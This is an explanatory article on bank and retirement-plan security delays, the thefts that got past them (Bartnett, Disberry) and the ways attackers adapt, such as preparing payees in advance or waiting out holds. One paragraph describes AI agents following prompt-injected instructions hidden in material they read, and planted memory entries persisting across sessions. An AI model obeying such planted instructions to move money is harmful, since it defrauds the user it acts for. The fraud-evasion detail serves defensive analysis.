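# How attackers adapt to security delays on compromised accounts

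## What a security delay does, and what it needs from the account owner

A security delay is a fixed wait between a sensitive request on an account and the moment the request takes effect. Banks, retirement plans, cryptocurrency exchanges and phone makers impose these waits on actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying a stranger or replacing the phone number on file. The wait gives the account's real owner time to discover and cancel a request that someone else made. A delay on a payment or withdrawal is usually called a "hold". Many banks, including OCBC in Singapore, use the term "cooling-off period".

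A security delay stops a theft only if someone intervenes during the wait, and most designs rely on the account owner to do so. If nobody does, a thief who requests a transfer on Monday gets the money on Tuesday. Attackers have had years to study this dependence on the owner and have found ways around it. These methods matter more now that software can also operate an account on its owner's behalf.

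### A 24-hour hold, part by part

The Dutch online bank bunq can hold a payment for 24 hours from the moment the customer taps send. *Security Measures*, a set of bunq help pages, lists events that can trigger a hold, including a first payment to a new recipient, a change to the daily limit, a login on a new device and an accepted invitation to a joint account. An earlier page on the same hold adds that bunq notifies the customer of the delay. The customer can then open the payment in the app and cancel it, which returns the full amount. If the customer does nothing, the payment goes out automatically when the 24 hours are up.

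That episode contains all five parts of a security delay, each of which designers vary: a triggering event, a length, a message to the owner (the owner notice), a right to cancel, and a rule for what happens if nobody answers.

A delay can be triggered by the payment itself, as at bunq, or by an earlier step. DBS, another Singapore bank, imposes a 12-hour wait when a customer adds a recipient, raises a transfer limit or changes contact details, according to its *Cooling Period for selected digibank transactions*. Lowering a limit takes effect at once because a thief gains nothing from it. In the UK, by contrast, HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* let a bank delay a payment that its customer has authorised only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the order resulted from someone else's fraud or dishonesty.

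Security delays range from an hour to a week. In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* suggested a one-hour lag, which is so far only a proposal. The UK rule lets a bank delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. *Preventing Account Takeovers on Centralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Mirani, Kaoudis and Sultanik, 2025) recommends at least 24 hours and potentially up to a week, depending on how sensitive the action is. A delay also has to be hard to shorten. bunq tells customers that even its support team cannot release a payment early, and switching the feature off takes 24 hours too. Without that second wait, an intruder could switch the feature off before making a payment.

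At bunq and DBS, a delayed request goes through if the owner doesn't respond. This is convenient because most delayed requests are genuine and few customers want to confirm everything twice, but it means the bank can't tell an absent owner from a consenting one. Under the UK rule, by contrast, the bank uses the delay to make enquiries and decide for itself whether to execute the order, and it must tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it by the end of the next business day.

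### Who is making the request

Most security delays were built to counter account takeover, in which someone other than the owner obtains the means to log in, or to pass as the owner, and uses the account. The Federal Reserve's *Understanding Account Takeover Fraud* divides a takeover into three phases: collecting credentials, accessing the account and turning that access into money. During the access phase, criminals check balances, spending patterns and transaction limits, then change the contact information and passwords to lock the owner out. The Federal Reserve points out that the lockout can also expose them, because an owner who cannot log in will probably call the bank.

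Money taken in this way is unauthorised fraud, in which a third party makes the payment without the account holder's authorisation. The UK government distinguished it from authorised push payment (APP) fraud in a July 2026 call for evidence, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes call for evidence in relation to unauthorised fraud* (2026). In APP fraud, a criminal deceives the account holder into sending the payment. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. Banks report scams in which it is unclear when the victim lost control, according to anecdotal feedback in Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026).

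A delay gives the victim of an account takeover time to find out about it, while the victim of APP fraud, who made the payment, needs time to reconsider. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Banks launch enhanced safeguards to better protect accounts from scammers* describes a 24-hour hold in Singapore as a "cognitive break" for victims of APP fraud, and the Reserve Bank of India likewise hopes that a lag will interrupt the fraudster's psychological influence over the payer.

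Software can also make the request. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, files or payments, often in sessions where its user has already logged in. Agents are particularly vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Some assistants and agents also have persistent memory, which carries information from one session into later ones, so a planted instruction can outlast the conversation in which it arrived. An injected payment doesn't fit either category of fraud well, because it can happen without anyone stealing the login or deceiving the owner.

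### Four conditions, and how attackers go after them

For a delay to prevent a loss, four things have to be true:

1. The delay applies to the request.
2. The owner learns of the pending action in time.
3. The owner recognises the action as wrong.
4. The owner can still stop it.

Every delay has exemptions, meaning conditions under which it does not apply, because nobody would tolerate a wait on every payment. The Indian proposal covers only transfers of ₹10,000 or more. Transactions above that amount make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but about 98.5% of their value. The proposal would also let customers whitelist a payee, so that later payments to that payee go through without the delay.

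The second condition depends on where the notice goes. A thief who already reads the owner's email will also see a warning sent there. Mirani and colleagues therefore advise exchanges to send alerts inside their own app instead of by email or text message, and to display them conspicuously at the next login. When somebody changes the contact details on an account, DBS keeps sending notifications and one-time passwords to the old details for the full 12 hours.

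Evidence on the third condition is discouraging. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2022) recruited Americans for what they presented as a psychological study of mental rotation and had them create accounts on its website. A week later, 119 of the 229 people in the final sample received an email about a login they had not made. Only 26 of them (22%) changed their password within the two days allowed, although about 80% of all participants had seen their notification. Some of those who did nothing had reacted without much thought, others found the warning itself suspicious, and 11 claimed that the login was their own. The account was worth little, and the researchers expect that people would react more often for one they valued, though only 7 participants gave the artificial setting as their reason for not reacting. Changing a password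 is also different from cancelling a payment. Even so, far fewer people acted on the warning than saw it, so the number of notices delivered is a poor measure of how many owners will respond.

The fourth condition is harder to meet than it sounds. According to Suncorp Bank's *A payment hold to help prevent potential fraud and scams*, customers can cancel a held payment in the Australian bank's app, but they can't cancel it or see that it is held in internet banking, even if they made the payment there. Customers without the app have to contact the bank. An owner whom a thief has locked out has to do the same before the delay ends.

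Attackers have answered delays with four documented strategies:

- They wait while the owner is unaware, so that the delay expires before the owner learns of the action (condition 2).
- They prepare recipients in advance, so that by the time the money moves the account already counts the destination as trusted (condition 1).
- They act from a place or device that is exempt, so that no delay begins (also condition 1).
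- They persuade the owner to let the action through, so that the person with the power to cancel sees no reason to use it (condition 3).

These overlap in practice. Adding a recipient may itself start a delay, as it does at DBS, so an attacker who wants a prepared recipient must get through that delay before the exemption applies.

### A rough model of the loss

The formula below is an illustration to help compare the conditions. It does not come from a published study, and its inputs are mostly assumptions.

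Chance of loss = 1 − d · a · [1 − (1 − r) · e^(−T/m)]

Here d is the chance that the delay applies, and r is the chance that the owner reads a notice in time. T is the length of the delay in days, and m is the average number of days between the owner's own checks of the account. Finally, a is the chance that an owner who sees the action cancels it, which requires both recognising the action and being able to stop it.

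In the formula, e^(−T/m) is the chance that an owner who checks the account at random times, on average once every m days, doesn't check it during a delay of T days. Multiplying this by (1 − r), the chance that the owner doesn't read a notice, gives the chance that the owner misses the action. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that the owner sees it in time. To prevent the loss, the delay must also have applied (d) and the owner must cancel the action (a).

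If m = 30, the owner looks at the account about once a month, which might suit a savings or retirement account but is surely too long for one in daily use. Without any notice, a one-day delay ends before the owner looks 97% of the time. For a seven-day delay, the length that applied at the retirement plan of Abbott Laboratories, an American health-care company, the figure is 79%. If 80% of owners read a notice in time, and 90% of those who see the action cancel it, the chance that an owner misses both the notice and the action during a one-day delay is 0.2 × 0.967 ≈ 0.193. The chance that the owner sees the action is therefore 1 − 0.193 = 0.807, and the chance that the owner cancels it is 0.9 × 0.807 ≈ 0.73, which leaves a loss chance of about 27%.

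| Situation (m = 30) | d | r | a | Loss, 1-day delay | Loss, 7-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 97% | 81% |
| Notice, alert owner | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 27% | 24% |
| Same, but exempt half the time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 64% | 62% |
| Notice, owner persuaded to approve | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 92% | 92% |

On these assumptions, the length of the delay matters much less than one might expect. A silent delay would have to run for about 48 days before 80% of owners happened to look, while a notice gets that share to look immediately. Once there is a decent notice, six extra days add three percentage points and make no visible difference for the persuaded owner.

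The value of 0.9 for a is generous. In the login study, 94 of the 119 people who received the false alarm had seen it, and 26 of those 94, about 28%, changed their password. Using 0.28 instead of 0.9 in the one-day case raises the chance of loss from 27% to 77%. The r of 0.8 is close to what Markert and colleagues observed, and about two-thirds of their participants reported reading the message immediately. No comparable measurement supports the value of m.

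The formula's most obvious gap is that it treats an attack as a single attempt. *Phoenix* (2021), a design for a cryptocurrency vault with delayed withdrawals, points out that a thief with a stolen key can request withdrawals repeatedly, and the owner must cancel each one before its delay ends. If each attempt has a 27% chance of success, three independent attempts would succeed at least once 62% of the time. That figure is probably too high, since an owner who catches the first attempt will be on guard for the second. To counter repeated requests, the vault lets the owner cancel all pending withdrawals with one action.

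*Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes a subtler problem. An attacker who controls the wallet that receives delayed withdrawals does better to wait for the owner to authorise one and then take the funds than to start one. Any alert during the delay is then about a withdrawal the owner did request, so the money can be stolen even when r and a are both excellent.

The inputs also affect one another, though the formula holds them fixed. A thief who takes over the owner's email lowers r, and where an AI agent handles the owner's messages, r and a depend on the agent as much as on the person. Markert and colleagues warn that frequent notices wear people out, which lowers a. The most serious problem for the last row of the table is that a may rise with T. A deceived payer who has a day to think, or to mention the payment to a relative, might cancel it, and the case for holding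 APP payments rests on that hope. The Reserve Bank of India itself lists the objection that fraudsters may persuade victims to use the whitelist and so bypass the lag, which would lower d before a could rise.

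## Two retirement-account thefts and their waiting periods

A thief needs little more than patience to wait while the owner is unaware, and waiting suits an account that the owner hardly ever opens. A retirement account can sit untouched for decades, often in a former employer's plan, and it can hold a great deal of money. In 2020, Colgate-Palmolive's savings plan had 7,264 members with balances and about $3.3 billion in assets, according to PLANADVISER's *ERISA Complaint Alleges $751K Retirement Account Thievery*. That is an average of roughly $455,000 per member.

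Two American lawsuits describe, almost day by day, thefts from retirement plans that had waiting periods. In *Bartnett v. Abbott Laboratories*, the thief waited out the plan's seven-day delay. In *Disberry v. Colgate-Palmolive*, the plan allegedly paid out after three days, although its rules called for a 14-day delay. Both plans used the recordkeeper Alight Solutions, which ran the websites and call centres where members managed their savings.

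Nearly all of the details below are the victims' allegations, as retold in two rulings on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would add up to a legal case, so neither ruling establishes that events happened this way.

### Bartnett, day by day

Heide Bartnett retired from Abbott in 2012 and left her main retirement savings, $362,510.84, in the company's plan. The dates that follow come from *Bartnett v. Abbott Laboratories* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2020).

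On Saturday 29 December 2018, an impostor used the "forgot password" page of the plan's website to send a one-time code to Bartnett's email address. Bartnett says she never received it. The impostor used the code to log in, changed the password and added the details of a SunTrust bank account that was not hers. The likely explanation for the missing code, according to Groom Law Group, a law firm that summarised the complaint, is that the thief had already broken into her email.

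On Monday 31 December, someone claiming to be Bartnett phoned the call centre from a number with no connection to her and reported that an online withdrawal had failed. The call-centre worker allegedly read out Bartnett's home address and asked the caller if she still lived there. The worker then explained that a new bank account had to be on file for seven days before the plan would send money to it, so the withdrawal could go ahead the following Monday, 7 January.

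According to the opinion, Bartnett received a letter about the new bank account on 1 January. On Friday 4 January her husband tried to log in and couldn't, because the impostor had changed the password. Her husband answered a security question and set a new password, and Bartnett received an email confirming the change before any money had left the account.

The impostor phoned again on Tuesday 8 January. This time the worker asked no security questions and emailed Bartnett another one-time code, which Bartnett again has no record of receiving. The impostor asked to transfer $245,000 to the SunTrust account, and the worker arranged it. The impostor called again on 9 January and learned that the money would be available on the 14th. A letter telling Bartnett about the transfer also went out by first-class post on 9 January and arrived on the 14th. She phoned on the 15th, and the call centre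 froze her account immediately.

Bartnett recovered about $108,485, or 44% of the stolen money. In April 2019 a call-centre worker told her she would get no more. Abbott made an offer that December, but she says it would have restored only a fraction of the loss.

### How the seven days ran out

In this theft, the delay caused the first request to fail, as Groom Law Group noted in an earlier summary of the complaint. The owner's household gained a week to act, but no one removed the SunTrust account in that time.

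By explaining the rule, the call-centre worker told the thief when to call back. Keeping waiting periods secret would achieve little, because genuine customers need to know when they can have their money, and many banks publish their delays. The more serious mistake was treating the call as routine. A caller on an unfamiliar number wanted to move retirement savings to a bank account that was two days old, and nobody rang the number on file to check with Bartnett.

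The notice is harder to assess. The 1 January date for the first letter's arrival is doubtful, because the impostor added the bank account on a Saturday and the US Postal Service does not deliver ordinary mail on New Year's Day. Perhaps 1 January was the date printed on the letter, which could then have arrived days later. If the letter did arrive that day, Bartnett had the crucial information six days before the earliest possible payout, which weakens her argument that post was too slow. A reader could also easily take the letter's title, "Direct Deposit Address Addition", for routine paperwork rather than a warning.

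Bartnett had told the plan that she preferred email, and she alleges that an emailed notice would have let her challenge the new bank account in time. It might not have, because two one-time codes sent to the same inbox never reached her, and a thief who could intercept those could also have deleted a warning. But the email of 4 January did reach her. A phone call or text message to the number on file would not have depended on her email being secure.

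The events of 4 January matter most for the design of delays. The lockout alerted Bartnett's husband, much as the Federal Reserve would predict, but he could fix the problem himself on the website in a few minutes, so he had no need to call anyone. When Bartnett called eleven days later, the freeze was immediate.

His new password shut out anyone using the old one, but the SunTrust account stayed on file and its seven-day waiting period kept running. The impostor didn't need the password again, because the call centre would take the instruction by phone. Changing the password was the response that Markert and colleagues looked for in their login study. The household did so with three days to spare and still lost $245,000. A recipient account added by an attacker can stay on file after a password reset, so an owner who has recovered the login may wrongly believe the danger is over.

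A second delay, which no one seems to have designed, also gave a chance to stop the theft. The money took from 8 January to 14 January to become available at SunTrust. An instant notice of the transfer would have given Bartnett most of a week to object, but the plan sent a letter, which did not arrive until that time had passed.

### Disberry and the delay that never started

Paula Disberry left Colgate-Palmolive in 2004 and moved to South Africa in 2008. She was 52 at the time of the theft and says she had planned to leave her retirement account alone until she was about 65. According to her complaint, as federal judge Colleen McMahon recounted it in *Disberry v. Emp. Relations Comm. of the Colgate-Palmolive Co* (2022), the thief spent seven weeks preparing.

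On 29 January 2020, a caller posing as Disberry asked Alight to update her contact details. Alight mailed a temporary PIN to her correct address in South Africa, where, she alleges, the thief or an accomplice intercepted it. On 24 February the thief used that PIN to set a permanent one and had Alight replace the phone number and email address on file, so any later notice by phone or email would go to the thief.

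On 9 March the thief added a Bank of America account with a Las Vegas address. On 17 March the thief went online to request a payout of the entire balance to that account and to change the mailing address from South Africa to Las Vegas. The thief phoned the call centre the same day, learned that the plan did not pay by direct deposit, and asked for a cheque to be sent to the new mailing address instead. The call-centre worker arranged it during the call.

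The plan's custodian, Bank of New York Mellon, posted the cheque on 20 March. It was for $601,144.42, the full balance of $751,430.53 less tax. The written confirmation also went to Las Vegas. Somebody cashed or deposited the cheque on 27 March. Disberry tried to log in that August and found that her details no longer worked. She learned that the account was empty on 14 September, 178 days after the cheque was posted.

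The plan's own summary for members barred it from posting a payment to any address changed within the previous 14 days, according to the wording PLANADVISER quoted from the complaint. Under that rule, no cheque could have gone to the Las Vegas address before 31 March. Disberry alleges that the defendants failed to wait. The plan's claims administrator had already rejected her request for repayment, saying that the plan had reasonable procedures and had followed them. No court ruled on the dispute over the 14-day wait.

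| | Bartnett | Disberry |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in the plan's rules | 7 days after adding a bank account | 14 days after changing a mailing address |
| Age of that change at payout | 10 days | 3 days |
| Where the notice of payment went | The owner's home, by post | The thief's address, by post |
| Time from payout request to discovery | 6 days | About 6 months |
| Money recovered | About $108,485 of $245,000 | None by the time she sued |

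The missing 14-day delay probably would not have saved Disberry's money on its own. It would have ended more than four months before she first tried to log in, and the thief had already redirected every notice. Under the loss model given earlier, an owner who checks an account about twice a year would miss a silent 14-day delay roughly 93% of the time. With the delay, the theft from Colgate's plan would have looked much like the one from Abbott's, but with a longer wait.

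The 14 days might have helped if Alight had used them to investigate, because a review by staff, as under the UK rules, doesn't depend on the owner noticing anything. Staff could have found several warning signs. Alight's review later counted at least seven other phone calls and eleven login attempts in the first half of 2020 in which someone tried and failed to access the account. The phone number and mailing address were in different countries. Taking the money as cash before age 59½ also meant a 10% tax penalty, which a genuine saver would normally want to avoid.

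It's unclear whether the thief knew about any waiting rule. By 17 March the new phone number and email address were 22 days old and the bank details were eight days old. Eight days would have just satisfied a seven-day rule like the one at Abbott, whose call centre Alight also ran, but that could be a coincidence. Only the mailing address was brand new, and it was the one detail that the 14-day rule should have caught.

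### Two pensions that kept their money

The same person allegedly tried and failed to get money from two other pensions belonging to Disberry. NAPA, an American association of retirement-plan advisers, described both attempts in its report on the complaint.

The thief also targeted Colgate-Palmolive's traditional pension, a separate plan that Alight did not administer. The thief changed the address on file to one in Salt Lake City and replaced the email address and mobile number. But the plan required proof of identity, such as a passport or driving licence, before paying a lump sum, and the thief never received the payment.

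The other was a pension from a different former employer, the Momentum Gibraltar Pension Plan. The thief altered some personal details there too. The plan gave notice of the requested change by phone and email, using the contact details it already had, and called Disberry's financial adviser. No money left the account.

A real theft is unlikely to provide a better-controlled comparison than this one, which involved one victim, apparently one thief and three plans with different checks. But three plans is a small sample, and the description comes from a plaintiff who wanted to show that Alight could have done better. A more determined thief might also have forged a passport. Still, both successful defences addressed the weakness of a silent delay. The identity check worked without the owner's attention, and the message went to the old contact details, which the thief had not yet taken over.

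Under a rule like DBS's on old contact details, the Colgate savings plan would have warned Disberry on 24 February, almost a month before the cheque.

### Who had to answer for the losses

Both lawsuits relied on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law that governs private retirement plans in the United States. ERISA lets members sue a plan's fiduciaries, the people and companies with a legal duty to run it prudently and in the members' interest. A company can become a fiduciary without holding the title if it exercises discretionary control over the plan or its assets. The parties therefore argued much more about who had this control than about whether the security was good.

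| Defendant | Role | Ruling on the motion to dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| **Bartnett, October 2020** | | |
| Abbott Laboratories | Employer | Dismissed: Bartnett alleged no specific acts as a fiduciary |
| Marlon Sullivan | Plan administrator | Dismissed: a fiduciary, but she alleged no adequate breach of duty |
| The retirement plan | Held the savings | Dismissed: a member cannot sue a plan as its own fiduciary |
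| Abbott Corporate Benefits | Alleged sponsor | Dismissed: she did not answer the argument that it was no legal entity |
| Alight | Recordkeeper | Claim went forward |
| **Disberry, December 2022** | | |
| Employee Relations Committee | Plan administrator | Claim went forward |
| Alight | Recordkeeper | Claim went forward |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Custodian | Dismissed: it only issued the cheque as instructed |

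Alight argued in both cases that it only processed other people's instructions. The Illinois judge, Thomas Durkin, replied that paying out $245,000 was enough, at this early stage, to suggest control over the plan's assets. He also let Bartnett pursue part of a claim under Illinois consumer law. Alight argued that its security measures showed it took adequate care, and Durkin answered that they had failed to stop the theft. This is a fair point about the seven-day delay, but it can't be a general test of adequate care, since every successful theft gets past whatever measures were in place.

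Bartnett tried again to bring Abbott back into the case, arguing that the company should never have hired Alight. That failed too, according to PLANADVISER's *Abbott Lab Defense Again Succeeds in ERISA Case*. Abbott hired Alight in 2003, and the first security incident Bartnett could cite was in 2013. The judge also didn't think the earlier incidents made it unreasonable to renew the contract in 2015.

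In New York, according to ASPPA, a society of American pension professionals, McMahon gave some weight to the allegation that Alight had broken its own protocol by not waiting two weeks after the address change. She added that the facts, if proved, would almost certainly support an ordinary negligence claim against Alight, and warned Disberry that the deadline for one was approaching. She called the case against Colgate's committee "very thin" but let it continue. She wrote that ERISA required reasonable procedures but did not make a plan the insurer of every loss.

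After the parties had exchanged evidence, each side asked McMahon to rule in its favour without a trial. Disberry's lawyers argued that Alight knew its weaknesses from earlier thefts from other plans on the same systems, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Motion Seeks to Hold Alight Liable for Theft of 401(k) Assets*. Alight said that its security was reasonable and that Disberry had no evidence for any of her allegations against it, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Alight Solutions Seeks Summary Judgement in 401(k) Theft Case*. The committee blamed the theft on Alight and said there was no evidence that it had even known about the posted PIN.

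McMahon dismissed the case on 4 September 2024 because the parties had reached a tentative settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colgate-Palmolive 401(k) Theft Suit Reaches Tentative Settlement* (2024). The terms are undisclosed, and Kelley Drye's *Colgate-Palmolive 401(k) Theft Case Settles on Undisclosed Terms, Leaving Open Questions* points out that the court never said whether anyone has to restore money stolen from a member's account. A plan deciding how much to spend on better notices therefore doesn't know how much a bad one could cost.

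### How often this happens

There is no good public figure for how often attackers take over accounts that their owners rarely open, and lawsuits are a poor substitute. In February 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for new guidance on plan members' data and cited eleven ERISA lawsuits filed between 2009 and 2024, according to a syndicated consumer column published by the radio station WFMD. That would be very few for a country with so many retirement accounts, and the suits may not all concern thefts.

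The true number of thefts is certainly higher. Groom Law Group wrote in 2019 that a number of recordkeepers routinely refill accounts after a fraudulent withdrawal, even when they believe they followed all their procedures, so those victims have no reason to sue. Groom also reported a rise in attempts to impersonate plan members, without giving numbers. The firm later defended Colgate's committee in the Disberry case, so it isn't neutral about who should pay, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how often the industry reimburses people.

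Groom was writing about *Berman v. Estée Lauder*, in which another former employee alleged that someone nearly emptied her account in the autumn of 2016. Between 29 September and 18 October, withdrawals of $12,000, $37,000 and $50,000 went to three different banks, leaving $3,800. She learned of them afterwards from confirmations sent by post and her quarterly statement. Immediate notice of the first withdrawal would have given her a chance to save the other $87,000. Alight was again the recordkeeper. Buckmann reported in *New Lawsuit Against Abbott and Alight Could Clarify Fiduciary Responsibility for Cybersecurity* that this case also settled without a ruling on who was responsible.

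Bartnett, Disberry and Berman had all left the company whose plan held their money. An owner who checks often and cancels a theft in time has nothing to sue over, so court cases overrepresent people who noticed late. These cases show that inattentive owners can lose a lot of money, but not that thieves seek such owners out.

### Advice on notices and delays

The US Department of Labor, which oversees private retirement plans, published cybersecurity guidance in 2021. Its recommended practices, which include outside audits and multi-factor authentication, are not binding. The GAO requested new guidance five years later.

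Lawyers have given more specific advice about delays. After the Disberry suit, benefits lawyer Carol Buckmann's *401(k) Cyber Theft Lawsuit Highlights Recordkeeper Procedures* advised plans to text and email the old contact details whenever somebody changes them, delay any withdrawal requested immediately afterwards, and check identity with something stronger than a password. Mayer Brown's *A Cautionary Tale for Plan Fiduciaries and Service Providers* (2023) also suggests a delay between a change of contact information and a payout. The firm represented Bank of New York Mellon in the Disberry case.

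Such a delay would not have covered Bartnett. Her thief could read the inbox that received the one-time codes, so the thief had no need to change her contact details and apparently preferred to leave them alone. The delay would have covered only part of the Disberry theft, in which the phone number and email address were replaced three weeks before the payout request. To catch both thefts, a plan needs a delay after a new bank account as well as after a new address, and must tell the owner about each change through a channel the thief doesn't control.

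Neither lawyer's advice deals with a bank account the thief has already added. One remedy would be to suspend transfers, after every password reset, to any bank account added in the past few weeks until the owner confirms it. Bartnett's husband would then have had to decide on 4 January whether the SunTrust account belonged to his wife. A thief who still had access to her email could have reset the password again and re-added the account, but that would have started another seven-day delay and triggered another letter to her house.

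## Payees, withdrawal addresses and permissions prepared in advance

After a thief added a bank account to Heide Bartnett's retirement plan, the account only had to stay on file for seven days before money could be sent to it. Many other security delays apply only to new recipients, so an attacker who gets a recipient saved early may later be able to send money there without delay.

Since few customers would accept a wait on every payment, banks concentrate on new recipients. Bank of Scotland, for example, says in *How we protect you* that it checks the name when a customer sends money to someone for the first time. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, also considers whether a recipient is new. In *DRN 6133402*, it notes that an HSBC customer had never paid a disputed recipient before, but accepts that plenty of legitimate payments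 go to new payees. For cryptocurrency exchanges, Mirani and colleagues rate a transfer to an address the user added very recently as riskier than a regular transfer to one that has been on the account for some time.

An old recipient is therefore valuable to an attacker. In the loss model given earlier, a transfer to one has zero chance of being delayed, so the loss is certain however alert the owner is.

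Providers differ in when they stop treating a recipient as new. DBS requires only a waiting period, which starts when the customer adds the recipient. bunq requires a first payment, and as the rule is worded, one euro would be enough.

### Payees that nobody had paid

A payee saved during a failed scam can still lead to a loss later. In 2023, the director of a small company took a call from someone posing as Tide, the company's banking provider, who urged him to move the company's money to a "safe account". He saved the caller's account as a payee, but realised it was a scam and paid nothing. The following month, while making a genuine payment, he selected that payee by mistake and sent the scammer around £3,300. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4776624*, Tide took nearly a day to alert the receiving bank. That bank then took more than two days to block the account, and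 by then the scammer had emptied it.

The director argued that Tide should have gone through his payees with him after the scam call. The ombudsman disagreed, because the director had told Tide about the request for a transfer but not about the new payee. When he made the payment, Tide had also warned him that the name he had entered didn't match the account, and he went ahead. The ombudsman awarded nothing beyond the £100 Tide had already offered for its delay.

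The scammer did not have to plan a wait, because the customer forgot to delete the payee. A bank could guard against this by asking about new payees whenever a customer reports a scam call, or by deleting payees that nobody has paid within a few weeks. It could also start the delay at the first payment instead of when the customer saves the payee. The £3,300 would then have been delayed like any other first payment, even though the payee had been on the list for a month.

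Banks can also act sooner, when someone adds the payee. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4583178*, someone had added three payees in eight minutes. ClearBank, the bank behind Tide's accounts in the Tide case, argued that new payees shouldn't be a warning sign, because adding one doesn't mean that a payment will follow. The ombudsman found this hard to accept, since there is little reason to create a payee except to pay it. ClearBank was right that a payee can sit unused, as the Tide case shows, but an unused payee can still be dangerous.

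### Small payments that make large ones look normal

A recipient who has already received payments looks safer than one who has only been saved to a list. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, says that investment scams, which caused record losses in 2025, often start with smaller payments. These may not look unusual, and they make the later, larger ones harder to detect.

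A purchase scam in July 2025 followed this pattern. A TSB customer, Mr A, thought he was buying from a legitimate online seller and paid £24.33 on 14 July, £20 on 24 July and £717.42 on 27 July. The last payment was 16 times the first two combined. The Financial Ombudsman Service investigator who first reviewed his complaint (*DRN-5903662*) didn't think TSB should have spotted the fraud or stepped in. TSB was poorly placed to do either because the money reached the scammers through Mr A's account at an electronic money firm.

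A large first payment can also make later ones look normal. Between April 2016 and October 2017, a company sent £50,000 and then £20,000 twice to a currency-trading scheme that a court later found had probably been a Ponzi scheme. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5041303* could consider only the last payment. It decided that the payment wouldn't have looked suspicious to the company's bank, Cater Allen, because the scheme was an existing payee that had received at least as much before, and the company had made four other investment payments of up to £100,000 in the previous 12 months. The company objected that those payments had gone to scams too. If so, its earlier losses helped make the last payment look normal. The ombudsman also doubted that questions from the bank would have helped, because nothing negative about the scheme was public at the time.

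The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman took a similar view in its initial findings on a complaint against HSBC, describing a customer's payments as "out of character, at least initially". The customer's relative replied that even if the early sums were small, the tenth payment, of more than £10,000, should have set off an alert. That seems reasonable, because a bank that checks only whether a payee is new will miss a jump in the size of payments to a familiar one.

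In these cases, the early payments probably did more to reassure the customer than the bank. Someone who has paid £20 without trouble is more willing to pay £700, and having an established payee may be only a side effect. Some scammers send large payments to new payees. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 3764216*, an Ulster Bank customer's disputed payments rose from £1,585 to £20,000 in about a month in 2019 and went to six different payees. Of the six payments of £5,500 or more, five were the first to their recipient, so a hold on new payees would have applied to nearly all the money.

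### Thieves who wait for a payee to age

There are very few, if any, published cases in which an outsider breaks into a bank account, saves a payee, waits and then steals a large sum. One reason may be that waiting is risky for the thief. Each extra day gives the owner another chance to notice the intrusion, and thieves usually want to use a login before it stops working.

British ombudsmen reason in the same way when they decide who made a payment. In 2023, a NatWest customer, Miss B, disputed payments to a payee that someone had added through her mobile app on 3 March. The payee received £150 that day and four more payments by 18 May, for a total of £441. The Financial Ombudsman Service concluded in *DRN-4513386* that Miss B had made the payments herself and may have confused two payees for her partner. One reason was that a fraudster would typically have taken as much as possible before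 she could find out. Another was the use of her registered phone and usual security details.

The argument is sensible if thieves are in a hurry. But by the same reasoning, a slow theft by an outsider would look like the owner's own spending, both to the bank's systems and to whoever reviewed the complaint. Such thefts might be missing from the published record because nobody recognised them. There is no evidence that this happens often, but the shortage of published cases is weaker evidence than it seems that slow thefts are rare.

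Someone with lasting access has less reason to hurry. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6023326*, a company alleged that a member of staff had used its NatWest payment system to send themselves more than 190 payments between January 2018 and November 2023, totalling over £600,000, or roughly £3,000 each. An employee with a legitimate login is in a very different position from an attacker with a stolen one, though less so if the attacker expects to keep access for years.

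There is also some evidence that fraudsters let fake accounts age. DataVisor, which sells fraud detection, reported that 37% of the malicious online accounts it studied waited at least three months before attacking, according to eSecurity Planet's *Beware of Sleeper Fraud Accounts* (2017). Another 7% waited between a week and three months, and the remaining 56% attacked within a week. The figures are nearly a decade old. They cover accounts the fraudsters had opened themselves, so they show that some fraudsters are willing to wait when no owner can catch them.

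### Limits that rise with history

Banks could gradually raise the amount a payee can receive without a hold as its record grows, instead of treating it as new one day and trusted the next. For example, a bank could allow payments of up to £500 to a new payee without a hold, then raise the limit to three times the largest payment to that payee that has gone undisputed for 30 days, if that is more than £500. These numbers are invented, but the ombudsman cases show how such a rule would work in practice.

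| Payment | Limit under the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mr A's £717.42, 13 days after his first payment | £500 | Hold |
| The Tide customer's £3,300, to a payee never paid before | £500 | Hold |
| Miss B's £200, two months after her first payment | £500 | No hold |
| The company's first £50,000 to the trading scheme | £500 | Hold |
| The company's last £20,000 to the scheme, 18 months later | £150,000 | No hold |

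The result for Mr A assumes that all three of his payments went to the same recipient and that his electronic money firm, which could see that recipient, applied the rule.

An intruder could still send £500, £1,500, £4,500 and £13,500 at 30-day intervals, raising the limit to £40,500 on day 120. This would be risky because the owner would have four months to notice the payments. But the intruder would already have taken £20,000 by then, so a cautious bank might choose a multiplier well below three.

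The rule is much weaker when the owner has been deceived. UK Finance points out that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened, so 30 days without a dispute proves very little. In the last row of the table, for example, the scheme's first success raised its limit to £150,000.

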